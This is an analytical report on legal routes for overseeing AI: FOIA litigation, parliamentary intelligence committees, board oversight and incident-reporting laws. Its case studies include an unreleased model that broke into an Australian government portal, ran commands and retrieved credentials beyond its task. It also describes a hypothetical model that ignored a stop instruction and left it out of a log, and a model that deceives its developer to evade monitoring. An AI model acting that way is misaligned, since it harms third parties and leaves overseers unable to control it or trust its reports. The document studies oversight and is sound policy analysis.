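A request from a committee's chair carries more weight because a subpoena can follow, so agencies tend to bargain, perhaps by letting committee staff read a document without copying it. Agencies cannot rely on the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law on public access to agency records, because the Act says it gives no authority to withhold information from Congress. A committee could ask for the testing framework even if a court agreed that the public may not have it.

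The White House could still claim executive privilege, but its claim would be stronger for early drafts and legal advice than for a finished text that it has discussed with companies.

If an official defies a subpoena, the committee can vote to hold them in contempt and send the matter to the full chamber. The chamber can then refer the case for prosecution, but the Justice Department has repeatedly declined to prosecute officials who withheld documents on a President's instructions. The chamber can also sue, but lawsuits are slow. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019 and did not hear from him until June 2021, after the President he had served had left office. Developers might release several generations of AI models in that time.

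According to Law Street Media's *Who Doesn't Like Stephen Miller?*, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Raskin and Garcia may well chair the committees on which they now lead the minority, and could then repeat their request and back it with a subpoena.

They will also have a new body to question. The White House set up a Super Intelligence Force after its September accord with AI companies, and it first met in late October. Its task is to consider whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies to account, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is one of its vice chairs. If the Force only advises the President, FOIA probably won't cover its files. But the commission is an agency under FOIA, so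 its records are open to requests, and committees can call Ferguson to testify.

Congress has more power through its control of spending than through contempt. It could forbid the departments to spend anything on the testing scheme until named committees have the full text. The President would have to sign that restriction or Congress would have to override his veto, so members would probably attach it to a spending bill that he could not easily veto.

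Congress can also decline to renew a law that the administration needs. The June order created a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, through which companies and agencies share software vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse depends on legal protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Congress has been extending for short periods. A senior official admitted that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Congress could therefore ask for the clearinghouse's terms before the next extension, and it could let the law lapse without the president's signature. However, companies would then lose their protection when they warn each other about attacks.

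### Suing for the text

Anyone can request records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and a judge can enforce it. The Act covers departments and some White House offices, but not the President or his closest aides. A reporter could not use it to get Trump's conversations with Grok, but could request similar records from the Pentagon. Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records* (2026) describes a suit on behalf of a news organisation over records of senior military officials' use of generative AI.

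On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent its requests to the Treasury, the Commerce Department's export control office, and the White House's cyber policy and science offices. Only the cyber policy office answered the request for faster processing within the ten days the law allows, and it said it would need more than the usual 20 working days. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September. Its draft order asked the court to require a search by 15 September and release of the records by 30 September (Protect Democracy, 2026). Judges rarely grant such orders, but they have done so when records would soon lose their value, for example before congressional hearings on warrantless wiretapping in 2006.

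In September Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On 30 October the cyber office replied for all four agencies and withheld all 30 records it had found. This was the refusal that The Information reported. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, describes the accompanying index, which lists each record and the grounds for withholding it.

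| What Protect Democracy wanted | What the index lists | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The framework | A seven-page document dated 31 July | National security, the 2015 cyber law, and privilege |
| The legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE | A seven-page draft executive order dated 24 May | Privilege |
| The trusted partners | 28 records, nearly all emails to AI laboratories | National security, the 2015 cyber law, and confidential business information |
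| GOLD EAGLE's terms for companies | No record described that way | None |

The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information. Officials had reportedly called the framework unclassified in August, so either they were mistaken or someone classified it later. Executive Order 13526 allows classification after a FOIA request, but only document by document and under the direction of the agency's head, deputy head or a designated senior official. Protect Democracy should therefore ask who classified the framework, and when. The cyber office wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage", which doesn't exactly match any of the order's three levels of harm. Judges usually defer to officials on the harm, but they can require evidence that officials followed the classification procedure.

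The claim under the 2015 law looks weaker, at least for the framework. That law protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government, whereas the framework is the government's own document. The Department of Justice's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025) describes an earlier case against the Director of National Intelligence, in which the national security and statutory exemptions both depended on whether disclosure would reveal intelligence activities, sources or methods. Here the government relies on a different statute, so it may have to justify each exemption separately.

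Privilege is a closer question. The privilege for internal deliberation covers advice given before a decision, but the framework is a final policy. The privilege for a President's communications can also cover final documents. However, in 2013 Judge Ellen Huvelle refused to apply it to an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had circulated widely within the government, because she was concerned about government by secret law. The administration can answer that a voluntary framework binds nobody and so is not law. Withholding the draft order is easier to defend because the draft includes discussion with the Justice Department's lawyers, but it also leaves the public without the government's account of its legal authority.

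FOIA requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the parts they may withhold, and the cyber office claimed that nothing in the 60 pages qualified. The FBI did release some material from its papers on when agents may investigate AI-generated political content. It blacked out the sentence listing the "general triggers" for a review but left in its assurances about free speech, according to the Cato Institute's *The FBI Built Secret AI "Election" Investigation Rules* (2026). The release is of limited use for learning the rule, but readers can see which part is missing.

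By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the October refusal. These cases can last for years. In November 2022, a Cato researcher asked for a Justice Department analysis of a possible digital dollar. The department had not shared the analysis with Congress either. It refused his request in 2025, and his suit ended in dismissal in November 2026, according to the Cato Institute's *Why Is President Trump's DOJ Protecting Biden's CBDC Plan?* (2026).

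Protect Democracy has at least obtained the index, two months after suing. It shows that the messages to laboratories about trusted partners begin on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were apparently clearing organisations for early access to powerful models before they had finished writing the rules.

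## What parliaments outside the United States may be refused

Protect Democracy had to sue for the testing framework because a private group has no special right to government secrets, but the law entitles legislators on an intelligence committee to some secret information. Outside the United States, the statute that grants this access usually also sets out what the committee can't have.

A parliamentary committee may be refused information because the statute excludes the subject from its work, because a minister uses a statutory veto, or because the committee does not oversee the agency that holds the information. It is easiest to hold someone to account for a veto, because a minister has to use it. An official in the deputy secretary's position would be better off relying on an excluded subject or a gap in the committee's remit, since nobody would then have to decide anything.

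### Subjects the law excludes

Australia's Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security reviews the administration and spending of Australian intelligence agencies. Section 29(3) of the Intelligence Services Act 2001 bars it from reviewing the agencies' sources, their operational methods, or "particular operations that have been, are being or are proposed to be undertaken" (quoted in Malik, Nayak and colleagues, *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, 2026). The bar applies even to operations that ended years ago, and even if a review would do no harm. No minister has to invoke it, explain it or consider lifting it. If the invented project were Australian, the committee could probably ask what the model cost, but not why it kept issuing recommendations after being told to stop.

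France's parliamentary delegation on intelligence, which has four members from each chamber, may not receive information on "les opérations en cours" (current operations) or on "les instructions données par les pouvoirs publics à cet égard" (the authorities' instructions about them). The French rule is narrower than the Australian one because it stops applying once an operation ends, although operational methods stay off limits. But while an operation lasts, the delegation cannot see the order that authorised it, which would show who approved the use of an AI system and on what conditions.

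### Ministers with a veto

The United Kingdom's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) has nine members, drawn from both houses of Parliament. UK Parliament's *Justice and Security Act 2013* (2013) lets the ISC oversee the three main intelligence agencies, and other intelligence work that it and the Prime Minister list in a memorandum. The Act gave the committee greater access to information, including the agencies' primary material, according to the ISC's *Annual Report 2013-2014* (2014).

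The ISC can examine a particular operation on its own initiative only if it and the Prime Minister both accept that the matter "is not part of any ongoing intelligence or security operation" and is of significant national interest. The Prime Minister can therefore block such an inquiry by disagreeing. However, the committee can consider an operation, even an ongoing one, if the Prime Minister asks it to or if an agency or department volunteers information about it.

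A different rule covers requests for information. The agency or department must either supply what the committee asks for or reply that the Secretary of State has decided against disclosure. To refuse on security grounds, the Secretary of State must consider the information sensitive and think that the committee should not have it "in the interests of national security". The Secretary of State may also refuse information that they would properly refuse to an ordinary select committee. The Act does not require the Secretary of State to give reasons or to set an end date for the refusal.

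The British definition of sensitive information includes details of operational methods, so it would probably cover the weakness that the deputy secretary's engineers found. It also includes "particular operations which have been, are being or are proposed to be undertaken", which is almost exactly the Australian wording. That wording is decisive in Australia, but in Britain it only gives a minister a possible ground for refusal.

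Canada requires more from a minister who blocks a review. The *National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians Act* (2017) lets a committee of up to 11 legislators review any department's national security activity "unless the activity is an ongoing operation" and the responsible minister determines that a review would be "injurious to national security". The minister must tell the committee about the decision and give reasons. Once the review would no longer be injurious, or the minister learns that the operation has ended, the minister must tell the committee that it can go ahead.

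A Canadian minister therefore cannot stop a review just because an operation is under way. The minister must decide that the review itself would do harm and defend that decision to the people it excludes. The committee also reports each year how many times ministers blocked a review or refused information, so the public can see whether refusals are becoming routine.

The time limit is less effective for AI because a model that sorts intercepted messages may run every day for years, while an operation to enter one foreign network will end at some point. If a minister calls the model's use an ongoing operation, the statute sets no date on which the minister must review that decision.

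The time limit also applies only to reviews. Section 16 lets a minister refuse a particular document indefinitely if it contains "special operational information" and giving it to the committee would harm national security. Canada's secrecy law defines that term to include the government's means of covertly collecting or analysing intelligence, and the weaknesses of those means. The deputy secretary's failed test would fit that definition closely.

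Section 14 excludes some information outright, including Cabinet confidences, the identities of confidential sources, and material directly related to a continuing criminal investigation that may lead to a prosecution. When Parliament was considering the bill, one MP was much more worried about these exclusions than about the minister's power to refuse, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Ralph Goodale, the minister responsible, had argued that the committee could use its reports to embarrass a colleague who kept refusing. That remedy does not work against an exclusion, because no minister has decided to withhold the information.

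Canada deals unusually strictly with the deputy secretary's complaint that committees leak. Members need security clearances, and they cannot claim parliamentary privilege if prosecuted for disclosing secrets, even for something they said in Parliament. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld this rule, with only one justice siding with the challenger, according to Courthouse News' *Canada's top court backs controversial national security law*. The members can still be refused the documents, even though they have accepted a risk of prosecution that American legislators do not face.

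### Agencies outside the committee's remit

Germany's federal government must tell the Parliamentary Oversight Panel about events of particular importance in the intelligence services without being asked. In the invented case, analysts relied on a model for nine weeks and it then did not follow an instruction to stop, which could well count as such an event.

The government can refuse to inform the panel when it has compelling reasons to do with access to intelligence, when it needs to protect another person's rights, or when the matter touches the core area of the executive's own responsibility ("Kernbereich exekutiver Eigenverantwortung"). It must explain a refusal to the panel, and two-thirds of the panel's members can take the dispute to the Federal Constitutional Court.

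This applies only to the three federal intelligence services. The panel does not oversee the cyber units of the armed forces, so if one of those units ran the same model, the government would not have to tell the panel about it. The Bundestag's defence committee oversees the armed forces and can turn itself into a committee of inquiry, but it would first have to learn there was something to investigate.

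| What the committee wants | Who refuses, and on what ground | Reasons owed | When the refusal ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: to examine an operation | The Prime Minister, by not accepting that it is over and of significant national interest | None | When the Prime Minister agrees |
| UK: information | The Secretary of State, because it is sensitive and national security requires it, or because an ordinary committee would not get it | None | No limit |
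| Canada: to review an operation | The responsible minister, because it is ongoing and a review would harm national security | To the committee | When the operation or the harm ends |
| Canada: information | The responsible minister, because it is special operational information and sharing it would harm national security | To the committee and the expert review agency | No limit |
| Australia: to review an operation | Nobody, because the statute excludes it | None | Never |
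| Germany: information from the intelligence services | The federal government, to protect access to intelligence, other people's rights or its core responsibility | To the panel | No limit, but the court can rule |
| France: information on a current operation | Nobody, because the statute excludes it | None | When the operation ends |

### Why expert bodies see more

Several of these countries let appointed experts see information that they withhold from elected members. Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security can inspect an agency's records, enter its premises and question its staff under oath, including about a current operation. The Inspector-General could therefore ask for the log that omitted the instruction to stop, but the joint committee could not.

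Canada has written this difference into two statutes. The *National Security and Intelligence Review Agency Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2019) gives a separate agency of four to seven appointed members access to any information that any department holds, except Cabinet confidences. The agency decides what is relevant, and no minister has a veto. Section 16 of the earlier Act now also requires a minister who refuses information to the legislators' committee to send the decision and reasons to the review agency. The agency can examine the withheld material but may not pass it to the committee.

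Another Canadian official, the Intelligence Commissioner, approves or rejects certain plans that ministers have authorised for two intelligence agencies before the activities begin, according to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *Annual Report on the Access to Information Act 2024–25*. Judges in Britain similarly approve many surveillance warrants. A French commission advises on surveillance requests, and a German council reviews much of the foreign intelligence service's electronic surveillance.

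Governments probably give these expert bodies more access than legislators because their members are few, serve for years and do not compete with ministers for seats. Legislators might use a secret against the government at the next election, or the government may fear that they will. But the experts cannot cut an agency's budget or force a minister to resign, so a government can more easily ignore their findings. They also mostly check whether surveillance is lawful, and would need to hire engineers to judge whether a model is safe to rely on.

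A formal right of access can also be slow to work in practice. Malone (2025) reports in *6 years on, Canada's intelligence watchdog says it still struggles to access* that the review agency has complained of "institutional resistance" to its right to information. A Canadian committee that a minister has refused information should still urge the agency to review the matter, since the agency can publish findings about a document it can't share.

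### How many legislatures could receive a notice?

Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies by asking whether a legislative committee could lawfully be told about a government-authorised autonomous cyber operation while it was going on. In such an operation, software can attack without a human approving each step. They proposed a 72-hour deadline for these notices and looked for bodies that could receive them.

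They scored one body each in the United Kingdom, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia on five dimensions: a statutory right to secret material, a power to compel evidence, closed sessions, a power to publish findings, and a mandate that covers AI or cyber operations. Five of the six bodies had both the right to secret material and closed sessions, while India's defence committee had neither. They did not score Canada's committee, although they treat its veto as a model for reform.

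The notice they have in mind, however, would concern a particular operation that is about to start or already running, which many of the statutes exclude. They conclude that at most one of the six, the American intelligence committees, could lawfully receive it, and only for covert action. They think the exclusions were a condition of access, with governments agreeing to share secrets with legislators who promised not to second-guess operations in progress.

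This explanation fits Australia and France well. The count of "at most one" is less convincing because it depends on a misreading of the British Act. Malik and colleagues report that the ISC may consider a particular operation only if the Prime Minister agrees that it is not ongoing. They omit two other routes: the Prime Minister can refer a matter to the committee, or a department can volunteer information. A British department could therefore lawfully send the ISC a notice about a current operation within the committee's remit. Malik and colleagues also trace the committee's power to obtain information to a new section in a 1994 Act, but the 2013 Act repealed the old provisions on the committee and put the power in its own first schedule.

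Their account of some other countries is also incomplete. They score the German panel as having no power to compel evidence, but its statute lets it demand files and requires intelligence staff to answer its questions truthfully. They say Congress learns of American military cyber operations only through quarterly briefings, but section 395 also requires notice within 48 hours for the riskier ones. They looked only at specialist committees, which leaves out article 35 of the French constitution. It requires the government to inform Parliament within three days of the start of a military intervention abroad. It is doubtful whether a cyber operation alone would count, but France already has a deadline of the length they propose.

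Malik and colleagues disclose that they did the scoring themselves. As a check, they had three separate sessions of a language model score the same bodies, with an added question on whether each body could receive material about a particular current or proposed operation. All three sessions agreed on 30 of 36 scores. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.82 overall but only 0.24 for the power to compel evidence. The sessions exactly matched the researchers' scores in only 53 per cent of cases.

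More importantly, the answer to the added question for the United Kingdom was "no" in all three sessions, and the text of the Act shows that this is wrong. Copies of the same model can easily share a mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that a reading is right. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the check does not replace a second human coder. A lawyer from each country would have been better than a second coder.

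Their case for reform depends less on the count than on whether governments must notify legislators. The British committee receives a notice only if the government chooses to send one, and Canada's law, despite its advantages, does not require a minister to report an operation when authorising it. Without a required notice, legislators in both countries have to know enough about an operation to ask about it.

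### The Afghan data breach

British ministers tested this weakness between 2023 and 2025, in a case unrelated to AI. In February 2022 a defence official emailed a spreadsheet outside the government's systems without realising it contained the details of nearly 19,000 Afghans. They had applied to move to Britain, mostly because of their work with British forces. The Ministry of Defence discovered the breach in August 2023, when part of the list appeared on Facebook.

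Ben Wallace, then Defence Secretary, sought a court order to stop the press from reporting it. He later said he had asked for an ordinary four-month injunction. On 1 September 2023, a day after Grant Shapps replaced him, a High Court judge granted a super-injunction, which also forbade anyone to reveal that the order existed. It stayed in force for almost two years.

The ministry did not tell the ISC. It is hard to hold one person responsible for this choice, because it continued under Shapps and then, from July 2024, under John Healey in a new government. Ministers justified the secrecy by saying that if the Taliban learned the list existed, they might find it and kill people on it. This was a serious reason to keep the breach out of the newspapers, but a much weaker reason to keep it from nine legislators whose job is to handle secrets, especially as a minister had briefed Healey in December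 2023, when he was still in opposition.

Meanwhile, the government set up a secret scheme to bring people on the list to Britain, and had spent about £400 million on it by July 2025. Mr Justice Chamberlain, who took over the case, saw intelligence assessments that the ISC had not seen. He could question the ministry about the need for secrecy, but it was not his job to judge whether the scheme was a sensible use of public money. He warned of a "scrutiny vacuum" and decided in May 2024 to lift the order, but the Court of Appeal overturned his decision.

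Healey eventually asked Paul Rimmer, a former deputy chief of Defence Intelligence, to reassess the risk. Rimmer found that the list was unlikely to add much to the danger that people on it already faced, partly because the Taliban had other sources of information. The court lifted the order on 15 July 2025. Lord Beamish, who chaired the ISC, protested that secrecy did not justify keeping the matter from his committee. The committee demanded the intelligence assessments and, after reading them, announced an inquiry.

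The ministry had relied on Defence Intelligence's assessments to keep the injunction, and Defence Intelligence is within the ISC's remit. The government could have argued that a mistake in handling resettlement applications was not intelligence work, but if the ISC had asked for the assessments, the ministry would have had to supply them or reply that the Secretary of State had refused.

The UK government never had to give the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) information about the breach or consider the statutory grounds for refusing, because UK Parliament applied that duty only to information "requested by the ISC". The committee had never heard of the breach, so it could not request papers on it. A review at a fixed date would probably have helped more than a stricter test for refusing. Rimmer's review changed the government's mind, and a committee that knew about the injunction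 could have pressed for a review much earlier.

### What the EU leaves to national overseers

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies and many public bodies, but article 2(3) excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the system's use, so it covers a contractor running such a system for an intelligence agency as well as the agency itself. Recital 24 justifies the exclusion partly on the ground that the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. Malik and colleagues instead cite recital 27, which concerns ethical principles for AI.

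The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If an intelligence agency lent its model to the police for ordinary investigations, that use would have to comply with the Act. The company that built the model would also still have duties under the Act for any version it sold to civilian customers.

No EU regulator could demand the failed test or the incomplete log for the secret use itself. In Germany, the oversight panel could ask for them if an intelligence service ran the model, and the defence committee could if the armed forces did. The gap is larger in France, where the parliamentary delegation could not see the instructions authorising an operation while it was under way. The French surveillance commission would learn about the model only through its checks on surveillance.

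## Withholding by AI companies from boards, evaluators and regulators

An executive at an AI company needs no special authority to keep a fact secret. Staff sign nondisclosure agreements, managers decide who can open which files, and the chief executive usually has final approval over the papers that go to the board. The company can keep a bad test result to itself unless a contract or statute requires disclosure. Its executives have much less freedom to withhold that result from the directors, because they legally work for the board.

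### What directors can demand

Delaware law governs many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Section 220 of the state's corporation law lets directors inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their role as a director, and the Court of Chancery can order the company to comply. Executives usually can't use the company's legal privilege to withhold information from directors, since courts tend to treat directors as joint clients of the company's lawyers.

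Under Delaware law since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, directors also have a duty to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to their attention. The state's Supreme Court applied this duty in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), when it let a shareholder's suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker. Managers had seen repeated positive tests for listeria, which later killed three people, but the board had no committee or routine for hearing about food safety. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers have a duty of oversight too, which includes passing serious warnings upwards.

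Shareholders rarely win such suits. The law protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them, and bad faith is hard to prove against a board that received regular, reassuring reports. A director who wants to inspect records also has to know roughly what to ask for.

### OpenAI's board in 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days.

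Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund. She said he had also given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked.

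OpenAI's new board rejected these criticisms. Bret Taylor, its chair, and Larry Summers, another director, replied in *The Economist* that ChatGPT had begun as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Executives may honestly have thought the launch too minor to report to the board. This is a fair answer about ChatGPT, but it doesn't address the complaint about safety processes. That complaint seems to me more serious, because directors can see for themselves that a product has launched but have to rely on executives to tell them whether a safety review took place.

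The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the company. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and found that trust between the old board and Altman had broken down. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, that concerns about product safety had not driven the decision to remove Altman, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't tell which of Toner's claims WilmerHale accepted.

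The old board's main source on Altman had been another executive. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, testified in October 2025 that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman, set to disappear because he worried about leaks. He said much of the material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee made up of directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Altman sat on it until September 2024. The committee can delay a release, but it depends on staff to tell it what has gone wrong. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, material changes to the framework go to this committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, which oversees risk for European purposes. The framework's section on incidents says that staff assess an incident, notify "appropriate internal teams" and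 analyse whether the law requires an outside report, but it doesn't say who decides or require anyone to tell the committee. OpenAI's separate incident response plan may do so. If it doesn't, the committee could ask for a regular list of the incidents that staff decided not to report.

### What companies must tell regulators

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It puts extra duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the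 police, within 24 hours.

Few incidents will qualify. Three of the four kinds require actual harm:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes about, which the law defines by reference to more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage

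The fourth, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. A company can redact the safety documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The law gives companies no similar power to redact incident reports, which the public cannot obtain, but a report need only contain "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

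The company in the invented case might have trouble using SB 53 even if it wanted to. Its model left an instruction out of a log, which could count as deception under the law's fourth category. But the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer, so a secrecy clause in the department's contract could remove the company's duty to report.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is largely similar to the laws of California and New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's definition of an incident but has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. That period starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.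 California's starts on "discovering" an incident, and a company could argue that it hasn't discovered one until its investigators have finished.

New York's RAISE Act also sets a 72-hour deadline for reports. Governor Kathy Hochul's office said in December 2025 that these would go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The bill that legislators passed that June was broader and covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, if this gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Hochul's amendments brought the text much closer to California's law.

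In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Under a voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, a company has two days from learning of its model's involvement to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

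| Law | Who receives the report | Time allowed | What the company may redact | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if life is at risk | Secrets and security details in published documents, with reasons | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
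| Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | 72 hours, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if life is at risk | The same as in California | $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code | The AI Office | 2 to 15 days | Little in safety documents for the AI Office, more in public summaries | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Illinois figure comes from Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*, written before the governor signed the bill. The American fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum fine for one violation is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but face no fine under the Act for failing to do so.

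### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an internal model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model had trouble finding the figure, and on 18 June it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by the agency Services Australia, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of the company's statement. The company's models had also visited the sites of three other Australian public bodies and used an exposed access key on one of them.

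The best evidence of when OpenAI knew comes from almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the company's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of past training runs that began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The 84 days that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about therefore divide into 55 in which OpenAI had apparently not noticed the breach and 29 in which it had. (The total mixes an American date with an Australian one, and is 83 in either time zone.)

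Reporting deadlines apply only to the second period. Taking 12 August as the discovery date, they would have run as follows.

| Law | Deadline | Was this a reportable incident? |
|---|---|---|
| California | 27 August | Almost certainly not |
| New York, had it been in force | 15 August | Probably not |
| Illinois, had it been in force | 15 August | Almost certainly not |
| EU code, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | Doubtful |

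OpenAI's email came two weeks after the Californian deadline, but the company probably broke no Californian reporting rule. Nobody died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth category of reportable incident covers deception of the developer. The model bypassed an Australian agency's controls, but there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI. The incident probably falls outside the Illinois definition too.

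It is less clear how European rules apply. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI has signed the whole code, and running commands on a government server could well be a serious cybersecurity breach. But the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and it defines a serious incident as one that causes harm such as injury, disruption to infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights. OpenAI could argue that these rules don't cover an unreleased model reading Australian statistics.

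A Californian prosecutor might do better to ask whether OpenAI followed its own framework, since SB 53 penalises large developers that fail to follow theirs. The framework commits the company to running models in a sandbox "with restricted egress by default", meaning limited access to the outside world. OpenAI can answer that the commitment appears among measures to protect model weights from insiders, and that a default allows exceptions.

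Even a prompt report would have gone to a US state government, not Australia's. California's law sends the report to a state office, which may pass it to the legislature, the governor, federal authorities or other state agencies. The law doesn't mention the victim or foreign governments, and Illinois's list of recipients is much the same. A company could comply fully with either law without telling Services Australia.

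The Australian government was slow as well. OpenAI wrote to a public tip-off inbox that staff checked once a day. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated its impact "low" and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear of it until 19 September, nine days after the email. The agency's head of cybersecurity also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything unless both sides agreed.

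### The reasons for waiting

OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovering the incident and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Early reports are often wrong, and OpenAI's email of 10 September was too. In it, the company said it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but by the end of the month it said the model had retrieved some. By then, officials had repeated the earlier statement in a briefing for their minister.

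But OpenAI sent the mistaken email after investigating for four weeks, so the delay did not prevent the error. It could have sent a shorter notice in August, marked as preliminary, and corrected it later. California and Illinois both let companies amend a report for this reason. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026)). He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

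Security is a good reason not to publish an unrepaired flaw, since other attackers could use it, but it is also a good reason to tell the owner at once. The portal stayed online for those 29 days with a flaw that OpenAI knew about and Services Australia didn't. Trade secrets are an even weaker reason to keep such a flaw from its owner. OpenAI's email was five paragraphs long, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), and an agency can fix its server without learning how the model that found the flaw was trained. A regulator might need to know more, including the model's capabilities and safeguards, and the confidentiality rules in the state laws are useful in that case.

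The way a company labels an incident can also slow disclosure. In a separate case involving a wiki, OpenAI treated its agents' behaviour as misalignment, a research finding that a model was not doing what its developers intended. Hugging Face had handled the July attack as an ordinary security incident. The Next Web cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki case for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. A spokesperson said the company's lawyers had not discouraged an investigation. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports that OpenAI then wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents.

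OpenAI published those standards on 16 September, with six examples. The Medicare breach was not one of them, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that cases affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track", with an initial public notice as soon as possible. Publishing the details more slowly makes sense because the victim may need time to repair the damage, but the victim should be told privately as quickly as possible.

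It is unclear how much OpenAI's most senior people knew in early September. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Altman that month and said Altman did not mention the breach, according to a Guardian report that Bot Mutiny cites. Altman may not have known. If so, the company's chief executive was unaware of a matter that would soon reach two heads of government. That is a different failure from the one Toner described, but it would leave a board just as badly informed.

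Anthropic and Google also delayed disclosures in 2025. In mid-September, Anthropic detected a Chinese espionage campaign that was using Claude. By its own account, it notified victims and worked with the authorities while it investigated over the next ten days. It published its findings on 13 November, about two months after the detection. Anthropic had an easier decision than OpenAI, since it was reporting someone else's crime. In Google's best-known delay, the company made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March and published the safety information about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. Critics replied that the public was already using the model. SB 53 now requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, with no exception for public releases that the developer calls experimental.

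### What outside evaluators can see

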